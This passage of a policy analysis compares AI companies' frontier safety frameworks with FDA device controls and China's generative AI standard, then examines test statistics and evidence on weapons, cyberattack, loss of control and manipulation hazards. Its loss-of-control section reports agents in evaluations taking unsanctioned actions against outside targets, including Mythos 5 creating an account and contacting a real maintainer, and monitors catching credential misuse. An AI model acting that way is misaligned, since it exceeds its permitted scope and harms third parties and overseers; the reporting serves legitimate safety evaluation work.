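The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, which are smaller AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights. It had published plans for both in October 2024. The misuse plan included four layers: access controls, instant filters, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the filters. The threshold gave the company a reason to build these protections before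 it needed them.

Both this decision and OpenAI's about Astra began with a danger that the company could not rule out. Similarly, a device stays in the FDA's class III until someone shows that enough is known to treat it more leniently. Starting from what can't be ruled out is a strength of both companies' frameworks, because evidence about a new model is rarely conclusive when the company has to act, but it depends on the company being willing to admit its doubt.

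The security half of the 2025 decision is less reassuring. On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick for defeating the filters was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. That reasoning may well be right, but Anthropic eased the requirement just before it first had to meet it, and it needed no outside approval.

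### From safety levels to a strong argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has a table matching capability thresholds to safeguards, but the table now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do and another for what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and the latest revision, 3.4, took effect on July 8.

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The industry recommendation is that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects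 to meet this standard too, but does not guarantee it.

Other thresholds cover new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, and the automation of research. For each, Anthropic also recommends a strong argument and gives a few examples of what it would probably include. A reviewer can therefore no longer just check whether a listed control is in place.

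Anthropic's first reason for the change is that it can't say far in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Its record supports this reason fairly well, especially for the threshold on automated AI research.

Anthropic added that threshold in October 2024 and split it into two in March 2025. The lower one applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework replaced both thresholds with a single one, close to the higher of the two. Anthropic clarified the new threshold in April and revised it again in July.

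In the July wording, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so a normal ninefold gain per year would become an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

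Anthropic's July revision specifies that the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown in progress. For example, if progress would have slowed by half without the tools and they made up the whole difference, AI would be doing a great deal of the work, but the overall pace would be unchanged. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. The distinction is reasonable, but a test of one model can't determine whether the threshold has been met, because that depends on an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

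Anthropic's second reason is competition. If it paused to add safeguards while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. It now promises that if it has a clear lead, it will delay highly capable models until it has a strong argument that they are safe. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will delay as needed to match their protections. Otherwise, it may still pause but has not promised to.

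The third reason is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to add very expensive safeguards or even stop work. Williams and Freund note that this incentive could give a misleading picture of the risk. The problem is likely to be worst where the evidence is unclear, because a company can then avoid declaring that a threshold has been crossed without saying anything plainly false.

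These reasons do not all support the same solution. If tests go out of date, the company can update them more often. If competitors don't follow, a rule for all companies would help more than a weaker promise from one. If a company has a reason not to report a crossed threshold, someone else could decide whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic largely accepts the last point. It warns that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument, and it would prefer that outside bodies decide which arguments are adequate.

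### What critics make of version 3

Williams and Freund were most worried about the loss of the commitment to pause. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because it would no longer damage its reputation by breaking a public promise. Acknowledging in a report that the risk is too high, but defending the release anyway, would probably attract much less attention than breaking a promise would.

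Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability level without equivalent ones. Many readers had understood the commitment as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause, and on balance they would rather it be honest about its limits than make a promise it would not keep.

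In return, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and some internal ones, and explains what danger remains and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify it. A separate roadmap sets nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund value both but conclude that the company is still "grading its own homework", since it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

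They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does. It could also have made more commitments that do not depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, still approve each Risk Report. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has also been able to demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Without such a demand, Anthropic has to commission a review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. The reviewers comment on the report but cannot block a release.

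### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses much the same steps and calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A notable difference, at least in the September 2025 version, is that its tests have a formal alert threshold below the dangerous level, meant to give the company time to prepare.

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a successor might within months. Having a separate alert threshold keeps the question of whether a model is dangerous now distinct from whether the company should start building safeguards. It also makes worrying results easier to report, since an alert does not by itself stop a release. But it is hard to choose how far below the critical level to set the alert, and Anthropic had a similar problem with its sixfold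 buffer.

Once a model reaches a critical level, DeepMind reviews a safety case before general release. The 2025 version of its framework extended this review to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. Like Anthropic's later policy, the framework treats some protections as recommendations for the whole field, because one company's precautions achieve less if others don't adopt them.

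### How this differs from special controls

An entry in a company framework can look a lot like an FDA order. Both name a danger and match it to safeguards and evidence. They differ mainly in who controls each step.

| | FDA special controls | OpenAI's framework (2025) | Anthropic's policy (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the entry | The first maker drafts it; the FDA revises and issues it | OpenAI | Anthropic |
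| Who judges the evidence | The FDA, before sale | The chief executive or a designate, advised by an internal group; the board may reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on the risk from competitors' models |
| Who may change the rule | The FDA, by a published order | OpenAI's leadership, after advice from the internal group | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the trust |
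| What happens if the evidence falls short | The maker may not sell the device by that route | The framework calls for more safeguards or a restricted release | Anthropic explains its decision in a report; it must delay only in certain competitive situations |

Companies have some advantages here. They have access to a model months before anyone else and know how they built it. OpenAI drew its first conclusion about Astra within days, while the FDA allows itself 120 days to decide on a new type of device. The FDA also depends on what a device maker knows, but the maker can't overrule the FDA's decision.

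Who controls a rule matters most when a product is close to failing it. If a skin-cancer device missed the 90 percent minimum for sensitivity, its maker would have to persuade the FDA to accept a lower figure. Anthropic could narrow its own security standard without outside approval, eight days before a release. It published the change and its reasons, which at least allowed outsiders to object.

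Device rules and OpenAI's framework also treat competitors' products differently. A device maker can win clearance by showing that its product is as safe and effective as one already lawfully on the market. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but OpenAI's standard could still fall because of a competing model that no regulator had found acceptable.

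## How a pass mark is set and what passing proves

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves how strong their safety evidence has to be. China's national standard for generative AI instead requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. Anyone with the test results can check whether a model has passed, but a model can fail every question about one of the risks and still pass easily.

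### A voluntary standard and a compulsory filing

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it isn't binding on its own. The binding duty comes from China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI. Under Article 17, as the Library of Congress (2023) explains, providers of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for a security assessment and must file their algorithms.

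Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the standard turns the general aims of the Interim Measures into concrete criteria. The standard's introduction links it to the filing of services. An earlier version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), was more explicit about this link. Companies that filed a service were to assess themselves against the document, or hire someone to do so, and submit the report. A company could perhaps persuade the regulator with other evidence, but it has little reason to try.

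The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed generative AI services by October 31, 2026, including 133 added in the previous two months. Another 955 applications, which use models that others have filed, had registered with local offices.

### Thirty-one risks and one score

The standard sorts its risks into five groups. Most of them are types of unwanted content.

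| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 | 140 |
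| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, useless answers | 20 | 40 |

The provider writes the test questions and updates them at least once a month. The test must have at least 2,000 questions, but the minimums for individual risks add up to only 1,130. The provider can assign the other 870 to any of the risks, including ones its model already handles well.

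Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random and have people judge the answers. They also draw at least 1,000 for an automated check that uses keywords and classifiers. An answer qualifies if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of answers must qualify in each check.

The provider writes the questions to probe for the listed risks, and the test scores the model's raw output, before any filtering, so the pass mark does not mean that one in ten everyday answers may be unsafe. The standard gives no reason for setting the pass mark at 90 percent rather than 80 or 99. It also counts every unsafe answer equally, so a rude remark about people from one province lowers a model's score as much as medical advice that could kill someone.

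### How a model can fail one risk and pass

Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on incitement to separatism. That is 2.5 percent of the bank, so a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that fails all 25 and nothing else scores 97.5 percent. Even if the sample happened to include all 50 and the model failed every one, it would score 95 percent.

The same model could fail every question on two more risks of this size and its expected score would still be 92.5 percent. If it instead failed every question in the group on other people's rights, which includes harm to health, defamation and privacy, its score would fall by about 7 percentage points, with 20 questions for each of the group's seven risks.

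Writing more questions can make the problem worse, because the minimum number for each risk is fixed and doesn't grow with the bank. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the regulator was requiring companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions. If a bank of 20,000 had only 50 questions on separatism, a sample of 1,000 would contain two or three on average, and about 8 percent of samples would contain none.

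The standard has two tests for refusals. In one, testers draw at least 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The bank covers the 17 risks in the first two groups, with at least 20 questions on each. If 20 questions in a bank of 500 cover one risk, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model that answers all 12 and refuses everything else has a refusal rate of 96 percent and passes. But about one sample in 20 would contain more than 15 of these questions, and the model would then fail.

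In the other test, testers ask at least 300 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, geography, gender and health. The model may refuse at most 5 percent of them. This is a sensible addition, since a useless model that refused everything would do very well on the other tests. But the same arithmetic applies here. If only 20 of 500 questions were about health, a model could refuse all 20 and stay within the limit.

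When a rule pools results across hazards, a list of hazards therefore protects people much less than it seems to. The list in the Chinese standard ensures that the provider asks about each risk, but not that the model does well on any given one. The FDA's orders on medical software do match evidence to each risk, but they mostly set no numerical pass mark.

### A pass mark for each hazard

The obvious fix is to require 90 percent on every risk separately, but this takes many more questions because small samples are noisy. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5 percent of questions on every risk, half the rate the pass mark allows, and testers ask 25 questions about each. To pass on a risk, it can give at most two unsafe answers. It has an 87 percent chance of passing on any one risk, but only about a 1.5 percent chance of passing on all 31.

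With 200 questions per risk, the same model would pass on all 31 risks about 96 percent of the time. The total of 6,200 questions is a lot to grade by hand, but far fewer than in the question banks that companies were reportedly preparing in 2024. The regulator could also set different marks for different hazards, since 90 percent may be tolerable for useless answers but much too low for advice that endangers someone's life.

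Even with separate marks, a model could be tested on the same questions used to improve it. The standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it doesn't require them to keep those questions out of the final assessment. The FDA's order on imaging software, by contrast, requires test data independent of the data used in development. Woo, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in December 2025 that specialised agencies had sprung up to help companies pass the Chinese test. Some of that help probably makes models safer, but some may only improve their test results.

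### What the Chinese list leaves out

None of the 31 risks is specifically about help with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An answer that explained how to make a bomb might count as promoting terrorism or endangering health, and the list has a few catch-all entries. But providers don't have to write any questions about pathogens or malware.

The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But the passage was in a chapter of general provisions, and the required assessment covered only later chapters. The 2025 standard dropped the passage.

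Chinese authorities address weapons and loss of control elsewhere, in the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a third version of the framework in September 2026. But regulators were still focusing mainly on content and information security, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises the view of Zhang Linghan, a law professor whose university helped draft the standard, that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Zhang says the rules rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reports to the government.

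Zhang and colleagues take the Chinese standard's numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to set capability-based safety standards too. That may be optimistic, since the standard has numerical thresholds partly because it covers hazards that are easy to count. A grader can usually tell by reading an answer whether it insults an ethnic group. It is much harder to judge whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work, and a single answer can't show whether a model would escape its developer's control.

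### What a clean result proves

For a grave hazard, a regulator might allow no failures at all. How much a clean result proves depends on the number of trials. If a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5 percent of the time:

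(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 25 | 11 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
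| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

For the smallest samples, the table gives the exact value, which is slightly below 3/n. The Chinese sample has about 25 questions for one of the larger risks, which matches the table's row for 25 trials. A model could answer all 25 correctly and still have a true failure rate of one in nine.

Showing that a model fails at most once in a million answers is expensive. If an expert needed five minutes to judge each answer, three million answers would take 250,000 hours. An automated grader is much cheaper, but it makes mistakes. If it catches only half of the dangerous answers, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. Even at one failure in a million, a chatbot that gave 100 million answers a day would fail about 100 times a day.

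The bound also assumes that the company runs the test once and reports the result. A model that fails one time in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A company that ran the whole test 14 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one run without a failure to show the regulator.

Rewording the same question adds little evidence. A tester who asks each of 50 questions in 60 different ways gets 3,000 answers, but may learn little more than 50 independent questions would show.

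### Attackers and new uses

Even a perfect test of this kind gives the failure rate only for the questions the testers sampled. If they draw at random from a bank written by the provider, the result holds for that bank. It applies to real use only if the bank resembles what people ask.

Attackers look for the questions on which a model fails, and can reuse and share any they find. By the rule of three, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts on a model that fails one time in 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. At that rate, 34 independent attempts would give an attacker a 95 percent chance of getting past the refusals, although OpenAI's filters and monitoring might still stop the attack. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from each refusal should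 do better than one who guesses at random.

Models can also be sensitive to wording. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time after minor changes to the text, which an attacker can easily try.

Changes in ordinary use cause the same problem more slowly, because the old sample no longer represents what people typically ask. Monthly updates to the question bank, as in China, help if someone notices what people have started to ask.

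### Proposals for numerical limits

There is still a good case for numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies used terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so they may be unable to show that their thresholds are set at the right level.

Levy and Perl propose a statistical test that tries to avoid the need for millions of trials by estimating how close a system comes to failing. For an image of a pedestrian, the test makes many small random changes to the picture and records how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the tester can estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so during the test. The test repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for error.

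The idea is clever, but the margin is a serious problem. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees a margin of t with an error probability of α if the number of images is at least:

n = ln(1/α) ÷ 2t²

They give the example of certifying a failure rate of one in a billion with 99 percent confidence, and note that a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance. The margin can be no larger than one in a billion, so the formula gives about 2.3 billion billion images. A computer checking a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. Simply counting failures would take far fewer trials, but 4.6 billion trials without a failure is still impractical for most purposes. The aviation limit they borrow is also per hour of operation, while their test gives a probability per image.

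Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and might lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. They also acknowledge that the bell curve often doesn't fit language models when the changes are random typing errors. In one check, the method's estimates for such errors were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. That would be excellent for a pass mark of 90 percent, but the estimates would be useless for a limit of one in a million, because an error of that size would be 1,700 times as large as the limit.

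When the fit is poor, they propose testing a different kind of change, such as replacing words with similar ones, or certifying a narrower range of inputs and stating clearly what the certificate leaves out. This is honest, but it could produce certificates for whatever is easiest to certify. They also point out that a random sample may miss a narrow and catastrophic failure.

For uses that change after certification, Levy and Perl propose a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs and switches the system to a safe fallback. A car can slow down and stop, but it is less clear what a general chatbot should do, since unfamiliar requests are a large part of its work. They exclude deliberate attacks from the test because they want to measure ordinary reliability. This limit is reasonable for a braking system, but it leaves out most of the concern about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

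The most useful part of the proposal for regulation by hazard is probably the risk budget. A public authority sets a total failure rate and divides it among the ways in which the system can fail, taking account of how often each condition occurs. Suppose the total for a car's camera is one failure per million images:

| Condition | Share of images | Failure rate allowed in that condition | Contribution to the total |
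|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10 percent | 4 per million | 0.4 per million |
| Scratched lens | 1 percent | 20 per million | 0.2 per million |
| Sensor noise | 100 percent | 0.4 per million | 0.4 per million |

Each condition has its own limit, so a good result in glare can't offset a bad one with a scratched lens. The budget still allows more failures in rare conditions, which is fine if all failures are equally bad. A language model's failures aren't equally bad, and it is much harder to estimate how often each condition will occur. Engineers can measure how often drivers face the sun, but nobody knows what share of requests will come from people planning an attack, and that share could rise sharply if the model became known for helping them.

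For misuse, a pass mark based on the attacker's effort may work better than one based on a failure rate. The EU's code already does this for the theft of model weights, by specifying the size, time and budget of the team that companies must withstand. A regulator could require that a skilled team with a fixed budget fail to find a reliable way around a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. This would test something closer to the real danger than a random sample of questions would. But a pass would show only that one team had failed, and a different team might find a way around the safeguards within a week.

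## What evidence exists for four frontier hazards and how far it can be trusted

The EU's code requires all signatories to assess four hazards but lets them choose the tests. To write an entry like the kettle's for any of these hazards, a regulator would need a claim to test and evidence that the result holds in the real world. By late 2026 there is a good deal of evidence, though it is much better for some hazards than for others. Much of it comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, and it sometimes works with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

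### What the usual benchmarks cover

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that anyone can run on any model, is the cheapest kind of evidence. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, asked whether the benchmarks that companies already report would satisfy the code. They took five from leading developers' public documents, leaving out tests of coding and mathematics, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

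An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each question by which of the code's capabilities and propensities it tested. To check the classifications, experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

| Hazard | Questions linked to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the dangerous ability itself |
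|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2 percent | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 3,396 | 1.7 percent | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8 percent | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4 percent | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The 88.2 percent figure for manipulation is misleading because Prandi and colleagues linked the hazard to made-up facts and bias, so almost any factual question counts towards it. Most of the 844 questions on loss of control come from exams on ethical theory, which a model could pass without behaving well.

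The study is also weaker evidence about hazard testing in general than its totals suggest, because one general-knowledge exam and one bias test supply 89 percent of the questions, and the collection has no specialised tests, such as those on virology. The study does show that a company could not comply by reporting its usual scores.

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) started from the hazards instead. They chose 19 public benchmarks that they thought gave the clearest evidence on the code's four risks, and tested 18 models on 1,188 items from them. Because models may have seen the original items in training, the researchers reworded each one in several ways and also placed it in a simulated workplace.

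A human judge found that 83 percent of a sample of these rewrites still tested the same harm. The share was two thirds for manipulation and half for simple paraphrases of manipulation items. The sample had only 24 rewrites per hazard, but the lower share for manipulation is plausible because a change of tone can turn propaganda into ordinary campaigning.

This matches the code better, though the scores mostly describe how a model responds to a harmful request rather than how useful its help would be. Readers can easily miss such limits. In a survey of 21 people who tried the public dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

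### Chemical and biological weapons

For this hazard, a regulator would want evidence that a model with its safeguards does not make people with basic technical training significantly more likely to produce and use a weapon. Nobody can test that claim directly, so researchers test parts of it.

Questions about the science are the easiest part. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent on AISI's biology questions and 48 percent on its chemistry questions. AISI reported that by late 2025 frontier models were far ahead of these experts on the biology questions and catching up fast on the chemistry questions. But someone who can answer such questions may still be unable to do the practical work.

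Uplift studies come closer, though several test only work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Neither group's tasks tested the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that skill in 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants worked out the methods and chose the materials themselves, and the people who assessed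 the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three steps used in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised these steps on a virus common in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with a model succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without one (6.6 percent). People with a model did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent) and got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

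The trial was too small to rule out meaningful help from the models. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with a model and 19 percent without. There were so few successes that the true rate with a model could be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without one to 2.6 times that rate. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks gave a best estimate of 1.4 times, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

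A trial designed to show that a model gives no substantial help would have to be much larger. Suppose the model makes no difference and 6.6 percent of people succeed with or without it. Researchers would need roughly 1,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out, with 95 percent confidence, even a 50 percent increase in success. Easier tasks would reduce that number, but the results would be less informative about weapons.

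The trial may make causing real harm look easier than it is, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain a dangerous agent, join the steps into one project, or release anything. It may also understate what a skilled user could get from a model, since 40 percent of participants with a model never uploaded an image to it. The models date from mid-2025, and any trial lasting months will report on models that are no longer the newest.

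### Cyberattack

The equivalent claim for cyberattacks is that people cannot use the model to break into well-defended systems that would otherwise keep them out. This is much easier to test, because evaluators can build a practice network and let the model attack it.

AISI has two such networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The model also completed the other range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

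Other evaluators test models on real products. The security company Irregular gives a model current software and devices and a goal to reach, without planting any flaws for it to find. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in a modern mobile device. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

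The missing step is fairly short here. AISI's simulated networks are small, and the attacker starts with access to them. AISI describes no defenders who might notice and respond, though it is adding active defences to new simulated networks. Tests on real software avoid part of this problem, but they usually cover one product at a time, not an organisation with staff and backups. No test can show how many criminals will attempt attacks.

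A regulator would also have to define "well-defended". Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. One of the attacks Irregular recorded worked on a browser's code only because the testers had switched off a layer of protection. But OpenAI reported that in its own tests Astra had got through that kind of protection, and concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. Both findings can be correct, since the targets differed. A regulator applying a rule that relied on the word "hardened" could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same model in the same month.

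The claim also depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In a joint test, AISI and CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. A company could reasonably argue that its model adds little once a free one can do the same. That argument reduces the company's responsibility for the hazard, but people are no safer as a result.

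### Loss of control

A developer can support the claim that people will stay in control of a model by showing either that the model can't do serious damage on its own or that it can but won't. Anthropic expects such arguments to rely mainly on lack of ability at first, and to need evidence about behaviour as models improve. The argument from lack of ability is already weak for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software.

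OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on tests and safeguards released with the model, reports a simulation AISI used to test Astra's behaviour. Astra had to solve difficult cybersecurity challenges after earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to get harmful code into software that other people rely on. Everything was simulated, so nobody was harmed.

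When AISI made it more explicit that the internet was out of bounds, this happened in 2 of 500 runs, a reduction by a factor of 30. This is encouraging for users who write careful instructions, but a rule that required evidence of how often a model oversteps would also have to specify the wording of the test.

The choice of test matters just as much, since two tests of nearly the same tendency ranked OpenAI's models in opposite order. In OpenAI's own simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra behaved far better than its predecessor. But AISI reported that in its simulation, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

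OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra and its predecessor each generating a new final turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as using a credential without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of its predecessor's. It flagged nothing at the highest level, which covers actions that are part of a broader plan against the user's interests. By the rule of three, the rate of such actions could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks, assuming the monitor would have caught them.

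Some evidence for this hazard also comes from real-world incidents. In July 2026, during a routine AISI cyber test with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the technical paper, which counts 19 instances in 122 attempts. In the most serious one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on a software-sharing site and approached the maintainer of a real project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation had also found such cases, and that some of the models' attempts had succeeded.

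These results are still far from real loss of control, because the agents overstepped while trying to finish a task and AISI was able to stop them. But the activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team didn't notice unusual data transfers until July 28. A test of how long people take to notice and stop an agent would measure the hazard more directly than one that only counts transgressions.

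### Harmful manipulation

The claim for manipulation would be that nobody can use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions. "Distort" needs a careful definition, because a model can also persuade someone with accurate information, which most people would not call a harm.

Persuasion experiments mostly measure changes in opinion. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, let some of them discuss it with a model, and then compare their views with those of a control group. In December 2025, *Science* published a study by AISI and academic colleagues in which nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models.

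Extra training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and different instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model had smaller effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which gives researchers one way to separate manipulation from honest argument.

These results raise doubts about the EU's rules. If training and instructions matter more than size, a model below the Act's computing threshold could be more persuasive than one above it. A developer's test of its released model would also miss what someone else could achieve by training an open model further.

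An experiment estimates how often a conversation persuades people who agreed to take part and pay attention. Estimating the effect on a population also requires knowing how many people would have the conversation, which the experiment doesn't measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation persuades 5 in every 100 people and that a country has 20 million voters. A campaign that gets 1 percent of them to have the conversation persuades 10,000 people. If it reaches 40 percent, it persuades 400,000.

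### Too little effort to bring out a model's ability

Some weaknesses affect the evidence for all four hazards. One is poor elicitation, where testers fail to bring out all that a model can do. With agents, this can happen simply because the test ends too early, since evaluators usually limit how many tokens (fragments of text) a model may process during a task.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated how long a cyber task could be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate fell below 80 percent. For the best models, the limit was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that none of them could complete it.

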